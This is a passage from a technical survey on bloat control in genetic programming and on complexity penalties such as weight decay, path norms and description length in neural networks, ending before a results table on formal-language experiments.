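Poli and McPhee's experiments confirmed that this gives tight control. Poli and colleagues plot runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer, the logic problem from Langdon's long runs. In some runs the target was a constant 150 nodes, and in others it rose by one node per generation or followed a wave between 100 and 200. The runs that used the simple formula avoided runaway growth but drifted a little. This is to be expected, because the simple formula is meant to keep the average size at its current value, so chance deviations that a fixed target would correct can add up.

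The formula is exact only when its assumptions hold. In tournament selection, a program's chances depend on its rank and not on how much fitter it is, so the covariance with raw fitness no longer gives the exact change in average size. Mutations that tend to lengthen or shorten programs also change the average size. With proportional selection, the penalized fitness must stay positive, because it determines a probability. If smaller programs tend to be fitter, c is negative and the penalty term raises the fitness of larger programs.

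### Lexicographic and Pareto selection

Lexicographic parsimony pressure compares two programs by fitness and prefers the smaller one only if their fitness is equal, so it needs no coefficient. In the earlier table, it would choose the exact program with seven nodes over the one with nine, and would never choose the constant 1 over either.

This rule's weakness is that it depends on ties. Ties are common on the 6-multiplexer, where fitness is the number of test cases a program gets right. But when fitness is a continuous error, a program with 500 nodes and an error of 2.0000 beats one with five nodes and an error of 2.0001. A common remedy is to group programs into fitness classes and treat programs in the same class as tied, but then someone has to choose how wide to make each class.

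Another option is to treat size as a second objective. One program dominates another if it is at least as good in both fitness and size and better in at least one. The programs that no other program dominates form the Pareto front, and selection favours them. Among the four programs in the table, the front consists of 1, x + 1 and 1 + (x + 1)·x.

This front includes x + 1, which linear pressure can never select. For x + 1 to win, c would have to be above 1.925 to beat the exact program and below 1.65 to beat the constant, which is impossible. A user who wants to see every reasonable trade-off between size and accuracy therefore learns more from the front than from runs with different coefficients. However, the front always includes the best of the smallest programs, even if they are useless, and these can take up much of the population.

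### Rejecting programs because of their size

The Tarpeian method, which Riccardo Poli introduced in 2003, randomly penalizes large programs. If a program is larger than average, the system gives it a fitness of zero with a fixed probability, such as 0.3, without running it. For programs of 5, 7, 9 and 39 nodes, the average is 15, so only the 39-node program can be penalized.

This also saves time, because the programs the system skips are the ones that would take longest to run. A large program that is much better than the rest may still survive, and its descendants get the same chance in later generations. The user must choose the probability, which controls the strength of the pressure much as c does. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) combines the method with the theory behind the covariant formula.

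Operator equalisation, which Dignum and Poli proposed in 2008, controls the whole distribution of program sizes instead of just the average. The system divides the possible sizes into bins, such as 1–10 nodes and 11–20 nodes, and gives each bin a capacity. It then produces children as usual but accepts a child only if its bin has space. If the bin for 11–20 nodes can hold 200 programs, the system rejects the 201st.

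The method is based on the crossover bias theory, in which bloat results from the many very short programs that crossover produces. Capping the number of short programs removes that cause. A later version sets the capacity for each program size during the run, giving more room to sizes whose programs have been fitter on average. Rejecting children adds computation, however, because the system has to generate and often evaluate many more than it keeps.

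### Simplifying the code

A system can also shorten programs directly by applying algebraic rules, such as replacing y + 0 with y, 0·y with 0 and y − y with 0. These rules reduce 4 + 0·(x + 9) to 4 without affecting fitness.

Simplifying an expression can require making it longer first. For example, (x + 1)·(x − 1) + 1 has nine nodes and equals x·x, which has three. But with the ordinary rules of algebra, the first step is to multiply out the brackets, which lengthens the expression. A simplifier that accepts only shortening steps would therefore stop at nine nodes.

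Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping all the versions. It works as follows:

1. The system stores the expression in a graph that groups equal subexpressions together, called an e-graph.
2. It applies every rule wherever it fits and adds the result to the graph without deleting the original.
3. It repeats this until the rules produce nothing new or the graph reaches a size limit.
4. It extracts the smallest expression from the group that contains the original.

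Equal subexpressions share storage, so the graph can represent a huge number of equivalent expressions. If the rules place two different-looking programs in the same group, the method can treat them as equivalent, and the search doesn't need to evaluate both.

How well simplification works depends on its rules. A rule that replaces x/x with 1 changes the function at x = 0, where x/x has no value. No algebraic rule can remove a term such as 0.0001·x, although the term may have almost no effect on fitness. Rules that must hold for all inputs may also fail to simplify code that is constant only on the test inputs, like most of the protective code in Langdon's long runs. Simplification therefore removes exact redundancy, while parsimony pressure can also remove code that contributes too little to fitness to justify its size.

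### What theory proves about size control

Standard genetic programming is hard to analyse mathematically, so most proofs concern a much simpler system, the (1+1) GP, which has a single program and no crossover. In each step it mutates a copy of the program by inserting, deleting or replacing a random leaf, and replaces the original with it if the copy is at least as fit. One version makes exactly one such change per step, and another makes a random number.

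MAJORITY is a standard test problem. Each leaf of the tree is one of the symbols x₁, …, xₙ or their opposites x̄₁, …, x̄ₙ. Variable i counts as expressed if xᵢ appears at least once and at least as often as x̄ᵢ, and fitness is the number of expressed variables. The system computes fitness from the leaves without executing the tree as a program.

Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* that, with lexicographic pressure, the expected number of steps grows in proportion to T + n·log n, where T is the number of leaves in the initial tree. Roughly, the first term is the time needed to delete useless leaves, and the second is the time needed for random insertions to supply every missing variable.

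For search without size control, they proved an upper bound proportional to T·log T + n·(log n)³, so bloat can slow the search on this problem by at most logarithmic factors. For a single variable they also proved a lower bound of T·log T, so bloat does slow the search in that case. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) list the general case as open in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*.

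Less is known about a related problem, ORDER, where variable i is expressed if xᵢ appears before any x̄ᵢ. With lexicographic pressure, the time is again proportional to T + n·log n. Without it, the known bound is n times the largest size the tree reaches, and nobody has proved how large that is. The size is hard to bound because of a feedback loop. The system accepts slightly more insertions than deletions, and a larger tree has more places where an insertion does no harm.

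Lissovoi and Oliveto also report that, on both problems, a version that keeps a whole Pareto front finds the best program of every useful size in at most about n·T + n²·log n time. This bound is roughly n times the one for lexicographic pressure, but the version produces up to n + 1 programs instead of one.

Size control can also make a problem unsolvable. In *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) changed MAJORITY so that a variable counts only if xᵢ appears at least c times more often than x̄ᵢ. If c = 2 and the tree contains neither x₁ nor x̄₁, adding one copy of x₁ makes the tree larger without improving fitness, so lexicographic pressure rejects it. The second copy, which would improve fitness, is therefore never added. Without size control, the system accepts the first copy as a neutral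 change, and a random walk can reach the required margin.

In another variant, xᵢ must make up at least two thirds of the leaves for its variable, and larger majorities earn a bonus. Without size control, the search fails because the bonus rewards adding more copies of variables that are already expressed, and as the tree grows, leaves for the other variables accumulate too. If a variable has three leaves, two positive ones are enough. If it has 300, 200 must be positive, but random insertions would give about 150, and a surplus of 50 is extremely unlikely. Lexicographic pressure solves this by deleting leaves for the unexpressed variables until a single insertion is enough.

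| Variant of MAJORITY | Mutation with size control | Mutation without size control | Crossover with size control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of c copies | Fails | Succeeds in experiments | Succeeds |
| Two-thirds majority | Succeeds | Succeeds in experiments, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| Two-thirds majority with bonus | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The last column refers to a simple crossover that joins two whole trees and then deletes useless leaves. Joining can add several copies of a symbol at once, so the search no longer depends on a series of neutral steps. This crossover is very different from the usual exchange of subtrees, and Kötzing and colleagues' proofs don't apply to standard genetic programming. But the first variant is a clear example of growth that looks like bloat at first and later proves useful.

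### Program size and errors on new data

Genetic programming is most often used today for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. In this use, large programs are also more likely to overfit.

Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, derived a limit on how much larger a formula's error can be on new data than on the training data. Suppose that there are m training examples, and that programs may have at most s nodes and a depth of at most D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such program satisfies

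error on new data ≤ training error + C₁·R·G·√(s/m) + C₂·B·√(ln K/m) + C₃·√(ln(1/δ)/m).

The second term on the right is the penalty for fitting numerical constants. R limits how large the constants may be, and G measures how much the output changes when they change. The third term is the penalty for choosing a formula, where K is the number of possible tree structures and B is the largest possible output. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers.

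Since ln K grows roughly in proportion to s, both quantities depend on the ratio s/m. With four times as much data, programs can therefore be about four times as large at the same risk. On this view, parsimony pressure is a form of capacity control, meaning it limits the range of functions the search can choose from.

Depth limits matter less in the formula. When operators take at most two arguments, K grows with s at most like

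(4·cos²(π/(D + 2)) · M · L)ˢ,

where M is the number of operators and L the number of different leaves. Without a depth limit, the first factor is 4. A limit of 4 reduces it to 3, but a limit of 17 only reduces it to 3.89. With four operators and three kinds of leaves, the limit of 17 lowers the growth rate of ln K by less than 1%, whereas halving the size limit halves ln K.

The bound applies to all programs within a budget, so it depends on the largest size allowed, not on the size of the winning program. A hard size limit reduces the bound directly, while a penalty such as c·ℓ does so only indirectly, by steering the search towards smaller programs. Nomura and colleagues also note that the bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight.

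One reason for this is that K counts x, x + 0 and 0 + x as three structures, although they compute the same function. Choosing the shortest of them therefore can't improve accuracy on new data. If parsimony pressure does improve it, it has to do so by rejecting larger programs that compute different functions.

Many current systems also keep formulas small by adjusting the constants with a separate numerical method, such as nonlinear least squares, instead of leaving this to evolution. According to Nomura and colleagues, this generally improves results and can lead to smaller formulas that do better on new data. Adjusting constants is riskier in formulas such as exp(exp(c₁·x)), where a tiny change in c₁ has a huge effect. Interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of values a formula can take, helps to reject formulas with undefined or enormous outputs.

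Linear scaling fits two numbers, a and b, for each candidate f, and the system scores a·f(x) + b instead of f(x). For the target x² + x + 1, evolution then only has to find (x + 1)·x, which has five nodes instead of seven, because b supplies the constant 1.

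## How does a complexity term choose among equivalent networks?

Linear parsimony pressure lowers a program's fitness by a fixed amount for each node. Neural network training can do something similar by adding a second term to the cost function:

J(w) = E(w) + λ·R(w).

Here w stands for all the parameters, E is the average error on the training examples, and R is the complexity term. The positive number λ sets how much error counts the same as one unit of complexity. The many definitions of R differ in which redundant networks they penalize heavily. The most common, weight decay, gives some redundant networks a lower penalty.

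### The selection argument

Suppose that two networks with parameters w and v compute the same function. Their errors are equal, so

J(w) − J(v) = λ·(R(w) − R(v)).

Equivalent networks have the same error, so the complexity term alone determines which has the lower total loss, and the ranking is the same for every positive λ. For example, the neuron p·ReLU(−qx) computes the left arm of |x| for any positive p and q with pq = 1. If R is p² + q², then R is 2 for p = q = 1, 4.25 for p = 2 and q = 0.5, and 100.01 for p = 10 and q = 0.1. All three choices give zero error on the training data, so the complexity term favors p = q = 1.

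The least complex network in an equivalence class also determines the complexity of the function itself, which *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) defines as the smallest complexity of any weights that compute it. If R(f) is the complexity of a function f, then minimizing J over all networks amounts to finding the function with the lowest E(f) + λ·R(f).

When networks compute different functions, a lower error can make up for a higher complexity. A neuron that lowers the error by Δ and raises the complexity by r reduces the sum of the error and λ times the complexity only if Δ is greater than λ·r. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, describe connections that fail to reduce the error as "not worth their price". For padding, Δ is zero, so any positive penalty increases the sum.

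The network ReLU(x) + p·ReLU(−qx) shows the trade-off. The training inputs are again −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1, and the complexity term applies only to the second neuron. Without that neuron, the average squared error is 1/3. If R simply counts neurons, keeping the second neuron lowers the total loss when λ is below 1/3, and the left arm then has its full slope, pq = 1.

Now let R be p² + q² instead. For a given slope u = pq, the cheapest choice is p = q, which costs 2u. The total cost is then

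J = (1 − u)²/3 + 2λu,

which is lowest at u = 1 − 3λ. With λ = 0.1, the left arm has slope 0.7 instead of 1. In this example the neuron disappears at λ = 1/3 under both penalties, but below that value weight decay distorts the function and the count does not.

When the networks being compared compute different functions, choosing λ takes as much care as choosing the parsimony coefficient. Weigend and colleagues start with λ = 0, so that the network can use all its weights at first, and adjust λ after every pass through the data. They raise it slightly if the error is falling or is below a target. If the error is above the target and has just risen, they lower λ slightly, or by 10% if the error is also above its long-term average.

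### The main penalties

The table defines the main choices of R and gives their values for three networks that compute |x|. Network A is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), network B is the rescaled version 5·ReLU(x/5) + ReLU(−x), and network C is A with the idle neuron 0·ReLU(5x) added. All biases are zero.

| Penalty | Complexity term R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | Number of hidden neurons | 2 | 2 | 3 |
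| Connection count (L0) | Number of weights that are not zero | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute weights | 4 | 7.2 | 9 |
| L2 (weight decay) | Sum of w² | 4 | 27.04 | 29 |
| Weight elimination, w₀ = 1 | Sum of w²/(w₀² + w²) | 2 | 2 | 2.96 |
| Fan-in penalty | Sum over neurons of √(sum of squared incoming weights) | 3.41 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| Path norm, p = 1 | Sum over paths of the absolute product of the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
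| Description length | Bits needed to write down the network | Shortest | Longer | Longer |

The counts come closest to the everyday meaning of size. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) points out that AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for comparing statistical models, correspond to penalizing the connection count with particular values of λ. A count does not depend on how large the weights are, so penalizing it does not tend to shrink the useful ones.

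Geoffrey Hinton and Yann Le Cun proposed weight decay for neural networks in 1987, and statisticians already knew the same penalty as ridge regression. The penalty's slope for a weight w is 2λw, so the pull towards zero weakens as the weight shrinks. The L1 penalty has slope λ for every positive weight, however small, so its pull stays constant and can bring a weight to zero.

David Rumelhart also proposed weight elimination in 1987. A weight much smaller than w₀ adds almost nothing to the penalty R, and a weight much larger than w₀ adds almost 1, so R roughly counts the large weights. Suppose that two connections carry the same signal to a neuron, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and that w₀ is 1. If the sum is 0.5, splitting it equally between the two connections instead of putting it all on one lowers their penalty from 0.20 to 0.12. If the sum is 4, splitting it equally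 raises their penalty from 0.94 to 1.6.

Weigend and colleagues found that two equal weights no longer minimize the penalty once their sum exceeds about 1.1·w₀. Above that point, one weight grows while the other shrinks. The smaller weight never quite reaches zero, because the penalty is flat there. If w₀ is very large, weight elimination becomes weight decay.

If we interpret J as the negative logarithm of a probability, the complexity term represents an assumption about how the weights are distributed, made before seeing any data. For weight decay, the assumed distribution is a bell curve centered on zero. For weight elimination, it is roughly a mixture, with irrelevant weights in a narrow bump around zero and relevant ones spread evenly over a wide range.

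Group penalties act on all the weights of a neuron together. Philipp and Carbonell (2017), in *Nonparametric Neural Networks*, penalize the norm of each neuron's vector of incoming weights (its fan-in) or outgoing weights (its fan-out). Such a penalty can set the whole vector to zero, so the neuron can be deleted. Philipp and Carbonell also proved that with either penalty some finite network minimizes the training objective, even if the architecture may grow without limit. Without a complexity term, ever larger networks might keep lowering the objective.

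Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, looked for a measure that is the same for all rescaled versions of a ReLU network. A path runs from an input to an output, and its contribution is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one factor of the product and divides the next by the same number, so the product doesn't change. The general formula is

φₚ = (sum over all paths of |product of the weights|ᵖ)^(1/p).

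The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a computer can find the sum in a single pass through the network, layer by layer.

The path norm for p = 1 can also be described using the total of the absolute incoming weights at each neuron, including the output. Rescaling a network changes these totals. In a layered network of depth d, the path norm is the d-th power of the lowest value that rescaling can give the largest total. For example, network A has depth 2, and rescaling it so that its incoming weights are √2 and −√2 and its outgoing weights are 1/√2 makes the total √2 at every neuron. No rescaling gives a lower maximum, so the path norm is the square of √2, which is 2.

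### Measuring complexity in bits

Description length expresses both terms of the cost in bits:

J = |H| + |D:H|.

Here |H| is the length of a code for the network, and |D:H| is the length of a code for the data, given the network's predictions. The second length is the usual cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log₂ q over the examples, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Both terms have the same unit, so no λ is needed. Weigend and colleagues explain that their method needs λ because it captures only part of a network's complexity, and only approximately.

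*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) writes each weight as a fraction and encodes its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and has a short code. The weight 0.02234 is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes more bits. Penalties on the size of weights miss this kind of complexity, even though a network could in principle store its entire training data in the digits of one small weight.

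The two approaches also rank rescaled networks differently. For the function 2·ReLU(x), the weight decay penalty is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights are both √2. But √2 is irrational, so it has no finite code in this scheme, and the description is shorter with weights of 2 and 1.

A large network can compute a simpler function than a small one. In *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990) analysed the effect of averaging the outputs of several networks trained independently on the same data. Random events during training, such as the choice of starting weights, give each network information unrelated to the data. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld concluded that averaging almost always lowers the expected complexity of the result, although the combined network has several times as many neurons.

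### Penalties that merge or evolve networks

*Optimization of the Architecture of Feed-forward Neural Networks with Hidden Layers* (Burkitt, 1991) introduces a penalty designed to undo splits. Burkitt placed a layer of auxiliary units between the hidden neurons and the output. Each unit computes a weighted average of the hidden neurons' outputs, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

Once the network has learned the task, the extra penalty pushes auxiliary units to take input from the same hidden neurons, until each auxiliary unit uses only one. Hidden neurons with no auxiliary unit can then be deleted, and auxiliary units that share a hidden neuron can be merged by adding their outgoing weights. The auxiliary layer is removed at the end. In tests on small logic problems, the method removed many neurons but often did not reach the smallest network.

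Evolutionary search can also use a complexity term. In *Evolving Optimal Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Occam's Razor* (1993), Zhang and Mühlenbein evolved architectures and weights together, with a fitness function that combined a network's error with its size. Their networks were trees, like the programs in genetic programming, and their depth and width could change during a run. In *Balancing accuracy and parsimony in genetic programming* (1995), they studied the growth of evolved programs.

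### Why weight decay prefers four copies of 4·tanh(x)

A single tanh neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 4 computes 4·tanh(x). Its L2 cost is 4² + 1² = 17. If n equal copies share the outgoing weight, each has an outgoing weight of 4/n and an incoming weight of 1, so the cost is

n·(4/n)² + n·1² = 16/n + n.

The last column of the table adds a price of 8 for each neuron.

| Copies | Outgoing weights, 16/n | Incoming weights, n | L2 cost | L2 cost plus 8 per neuron |
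|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 3 | 8.33 | 32.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5 | 8.2 | 48.2 |

Weight decay alone is lowest with four copies of the neuron, so it selects a network with three redundant neurons. Squaring penalizes one large weight more than several small ones with the same sum, and each extra copy adds only 1 to the penalty for its incoming weight. No other tanh network with one hidden layer computes this function with a lower penalty. By Sussmann's theorem, every neuron that contributes to the function must have incoming weight 1 or −1 and bias 0, and splitting the outgoing weight equally among these neurons gives the lowest sum of squares.

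Adding a penalty of more than 7 per neuron gives the single neuron the lowest total, because going from one copy to two reduces the L2 penalty by only 7. The L1 penalty favors the single neuron without this extra term. With n copies, the outgoing weights always add up to 4 and the incoming weights to n, so the L1 penalty is 4 + n, which is lowest when n = 1.

Splitting a neuron a·tanh(bx) in two lowers the L2 cost whenever |a| is more than √2 times |b|. This can easily happen, because tanh never exceeds 1, so the neuron needs a large outgoing weight to produce a large output. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it can't shift part of that factor to its incoming weight.

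*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) gives a more general reason why weight decay produces copies. Suppose u and v list the parameters of two neurons in the same layer. Swapping the neurons leaves the error unchanged. If both neurons instead take the average, (u + v)/2, the sum of squares falls by half the squared distance between u and v. The average usually computes a different function, so the error may rise. But if λ is large enough, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, and the two neurons become identical.

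Ziyin's argument also applies to sign flips, with a different result. Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's parameters (a, b, c) gives (−a, −b, −c), and the average of the two is zero, so strong enough weight decay removes the neuron. In ordinary linear regression, the same penalty shrinks the coefficients but generally makes none of them exactly zero at any finite λ.

Other smooth penalties can favour copies too. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras (2001), in *Architecture-Independent Approximation of Functions*, penalized the sensitivity of a network's output to small changes in its weights. In one test, five of a network's six hidden neurons were copies of one nearly linear neuron, as were eleven of the twelve in a larger network. When the copied neuron was clearly nonlinear, the number of copies stayed the same in larger networks. In one case, the networks with six and twelve hidden neurons both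 had four copies.

### Why splitting a ReLU neuron is free under weight decay

A ReLU neuron can be rescaled, so its L2 cost has to be worked out at the best scale. Let a be its outgoing weight and r the length of its list of incoming weights, including the bias if the penalty covers it. Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing weight by s gives a cost of

s²·r² + a²/s².

The product of the two terms is always a²r², so their sum is smallest when they are equal, where it is 2·|a|·r. Every neuron in a network that minimizes J must therefore have incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) traces this observation, known as the neural balance theorem, to Yves Grandvalet's 1998 work. *PathProx* (2022) uses it to replace the sum of squares with a sum of products of incoming and outgoing lengths.

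The lowest weight decay penalty, 2·|a|·r, is proportional to |a|, not a². It is 2 for a single copy of ReLU(x), and 1 + 1 = 2 for two copies with shares of 0.5. Any number of copies has the same total penalty if their shares are all positive. Shares of 3 and −2 have a penalty of 6 + 4 = 10, so weight decay rules out copies whose shares have opposite signs.

The L1 penalty is higher for the split even when each neuron's weights are rescaled to minimize it. For a neuron with one incoming weight b and outgoing weight a, the minimum is 2·√|ab|, so the penalty is 2 for ReLU(x) and 2.83 for its two halves together.

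The proportional penalty also lets weight decay set whole ReLU neurons to zero, as in the example with u = 1 − 3λ. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) describes weight decay in these networks as equivalent to a type of L1 penalty. Unlike the plain L1 penalty, it adds up the contributions of neurons instead of individual weights.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out how this happens during training in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the difference a² − r² shrinks exponentially at a rate set by λ, so every neuron approaches balance. A neuron that is inactive on all the training inputs also shrinks exponentially, because the error doesn't depend on its weights and only the penalty changes them.

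Xu and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons on four points from a function that needs only two neurons. The network fitted the data closely after 447 passes. The neurons' weights then shrank and slowly changed direction, and by pass 80,000 the active neurons had gathered into two tight groups. Each group acts like a single neuron, but merging its members into one would not lower the weight decay penalty.

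### Deeper networks

Splitting a single ReLU neuron in two, at any depth, need not change the weight decay penalty. If each copy has the original incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights divided by √2, the function and the sum of squares stay the same. Duplicating a whole chain of neurons, however, increases the penalty if the chain has more than one hidden layer. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) studied networks that add up the outputs of separate subnetworks, each with L layers of weights. If a subnetwork has one neuron per layer, no biases and weights whose product is P > 0, its smallest possible L2 penalty is L·P^(2/L). Replacing the subnetwork with two separate copies that each compute half of its output multiplies this minimum by 2^(1 − 2/L), which is 1 for two layers of weights, 1.26 for three and 1.41 for four.

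The same formula shows how inserting a layer changes the weight-decay penalty. With two weights, 8·ReLU(x) has a penalty of at least 16. With three weights of 2 each, it becomes 2·ReLU(2·ReLU(2x)), and the penalty falls to 12. For ReLU(x), the extra layer raises the minimum penalty from 2 to 3. The two versions have the same minimum penalty, 6.75, at a slope of 3.375, and the deeper network has the lower penalty above that slope.

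The same effect occurs with the L1 penalty, but only at slopes above about 11.4. Inserting a layer that passes each value through unchanged does not increase the path norm, but it always increases the counts and the description length.

### Which padding does each penalty remove?

The next table compares the penalties for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that ReLU neurons have their best scale, split neurons have shares of the same sign, and the output bias is not penalized. "Charged to zero" means that padding adds to the penalty until the relevant weights reach zero, after which the idle neuron adds nothing.

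| Penalty | Zero incoming or outgoing weight | Split ReLU neuron | Split tanh neuron | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | Charged | Charged | Charged | Charged |
| Connection count | Charged to zero | Charged | Charged | Charged to zero |
| L1 | Charged to zero | Charged | Charged | Charged to zero |
| L2 | Charged to zero | Free | Rewarded if the outgoing weight is large | Charged to zero |
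| Weight elimination | Charged to zero | Charged | Depends on w₀ | Charged to zero |
| Fan-in penalty | Charged to zero | Charged | Sometimes rewarded | Charged to zero |
| Path norm, p = 1 | Free | Free | Free | Charged to zero |
| Path norm, p = 2 | Free | Rewarded | Rewarded | Charged to zero |
| Description length | Charged | Charged | Charged | Charged |

The path norm's first column follows from its definition. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, every path through it has a product of zero, so its incoming weights can be any size without changing the norm. Philipp and Carbonell argue that a penalty meant to limit a network's growth should not ignore such neurons. With p = 2, the path norm even encourages growth, because splitting ReLU(x) into n equal parts lowers the norm from 1 to 1/√n, or about 0.71 for two parts.

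Weight elimination doesn't stop some weights in ReLU networks from growing without limit. If the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is large, one can grow while the other shrinks. The large weight never adds more than 1 to the penalty, and the small one adds almost nothing. This doesn't affect tanh neurons because they cannot be rescaled.

Adding the ReLU pair that forms a straight line increases all the penalties. The three-neuron version of |x| from earlier, with kinks at −1 and 0, has an L2 penalty of 9.66 at its best scale if the penalty includes the hidden biases, compared with 4 for the two-neuron version. Adding a neuron that is never active on the domain, such as 50·ReLU(x − 12), also increases all the penalties. The path norm increases because neither of the neuron's weights is zero.

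Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer changes none of these penalties. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) examines layers whose neurons are deliberately different. Two such neurons may be able to compute the same functions, but if one needs much larger weights to do so, weight decay affects which neuron takes which role.

### Why gradient descent cannot follow a count

The connection count gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The count stays the same when a weight goes from 0.3 to 0.299, and its slope is zero everywhere except at a weight of exactly zero, where the count jumps and has no slope. Trying every combination is also impractical, because a network with 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of nonzero weights.

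The slopes of description length aren't useful either. Changing a weight from 1/10 to 1001/10,000 barely affects the network's output but makes the description much longer. Another small change can make it short again.

Louizos and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation. They multiply each weight by a gate z, which is 0 if the connection is absent. During training the gates are random, and the complexity term is the expected number of open ones. This number changes gradually when the probabilities change. The gate, called hard concrete, works as follows:

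1. The computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates s = σ((ln u − ln(1 − u) + ln α)/β), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. The result lies between 0 and 1.
2. It stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. It replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

The last step makes exact zeros possible, and intermediate values let gradient descent work. Training adjusts α for each gate, while β and the stretched range stay fixed, as *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains. The probability that a gate is not zero is

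σ(ln α − β·ln(0.1/1.1)).

With β = 0.5 and ln α = 0, the probability that the gate is nonzero is 0.77, so the connection adds 0.77·λ to the penalty. If training lowers ln α to −3, the probability falls to 0.14. After training, a fixed formula replaces the random draw and sets this gate to 0, which removes the connection.

To remove neurons instead of single connections, Louizos and colleagues give all the weights of a neuron the same gate. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies the method to networks that model the behaviour of materials, where fewer active parameters make the result easier to interpret. Its gates are random only in the first training pass.

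Philipp and Carbonell use the fan-in penalty, which has a defined slope except where a neuron's incoming weights are all zero. At each step, they shorten each neuron's vector of incoming weights by a fixed length, or set it to zero if it is already shorter than that. For example, shortening (3, 4), which has length 5, by 1 gives (2.4, 3.2). They remove neurons whose incoming weights reach zero and regularly add new ones with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. In their experiments, a new neuron has about 50 passes through the data to become useful before the penalty eliminates it.

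They also had to change batch normalization, a standard training technique that rescales each neuron's input to a fixed spread. With the usual version, a neuron's incoming weights could become arbitrarily small during training and so avoid the penalty, because the normalization would restore the signal. Their version scales signals down but never up.

Another approach is to prune the network after training. Optimal Brain Damage, which Le Cun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1990, estimates how much deleting each weight would raise the error. It removes the weights with the smallest effect, and the network usually trains again before the next round of pruning.

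Because this kind of pruning evaluates each weight separately, it can miss cancelling pairs and neurons that have been split into copies. Training with weight decay before pruning shrinks the cancelling pairs, but the copies have to be merged, as in Burkitt's method.

In 1993, Hinton and Drew van Camp found a smooth substitute for description length. They added random noise to each weight and let training adjust the amount. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs few digits and therefore few bits.

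Abudy and colleagues kept the exact code length and replaced gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the value of J for each candidate, not its gradient. The algorithm mutates the weights and can also add or remove neurons and connections, so it can directly compare networks of different sizes.

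## What happened when the penalties were tried on networks?

Abudy and colleagues compared description length with L1, L2 and no penalty by running the same genetic search under each. Every search began with a network that already solved its task perfectly, to test whether the search would keep that network, simplify it or replace it with a worse one. The final network was always correct or nearly correct with description length but often much worse with the other three, although the differences were tiny on some of the easier tasks.

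### Six languages with known answers

The tasks are formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives each possible next symbol a probability.

| Language | Rule | Example | What the network has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | Some a's, then equally many b's | aaabbb | One count |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | The same with c's added | aaabbbccc | Two counts |
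| Dyck-1 | Matching brackets |() | One count |
| Dyck-2 | Matching brackets of two kinds |[] | The order of all open brackets |
| Arithmetic | Nested sums of 1's | ((1+1)+(1+1)) | The position in each open sum |
| Toy English | Sentences with nested clauses | dogs chase dogs dogs chase | Unfinished clauses |

The Toy English example means that dogs chase the dogs that dogs chase.

The networks are recurrent, which gives them a memory because a neuron can receive values from the previous time step. They are also free-form, meaning they have no fixed layers and each neuron can have its own activation function. The correct network for aⁿbⁿ needs only one hidden neuron, connected to itself, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The string must end when the count returns to zero.

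A network's description length covers its neurons, activation functions, connections and weights. The fraction code for weights encodes the numerator and denominator separately, each as a one for every binary digit, then a zero, then the digits themselves. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101. With one more bit for the sign, the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while the slightly smaller weight 399/1000 takes 41.

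The search ran for up to 25,000 generations in hundreds of populations of 500 networks each, and the populations occasionally exchanged members. Each population started with one correct network among random ones. At each step the computer drew two networks and replaced the one with the worse score with a mutated copy of the other. Mutations could change activation functions as well as weights, neurons and connections. Without a penalty, networks could grow until they overloaded the computer, so Abudy and colleagues capped each network's description length at about three times that of the correct network.

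Even a perfect network cannot predict every symbol. In aⁿbⁿ, each a has a 30% chance of being the last, so encoding n takes at least 2.94 bits on average. The test gap is the percentage by which the number of bits a network uses to encode the test strings exceeds the minimum for the language.

### How each penalty changed a correct network

The table shows the description length of the final networks in bits, with the test gap in brackets.

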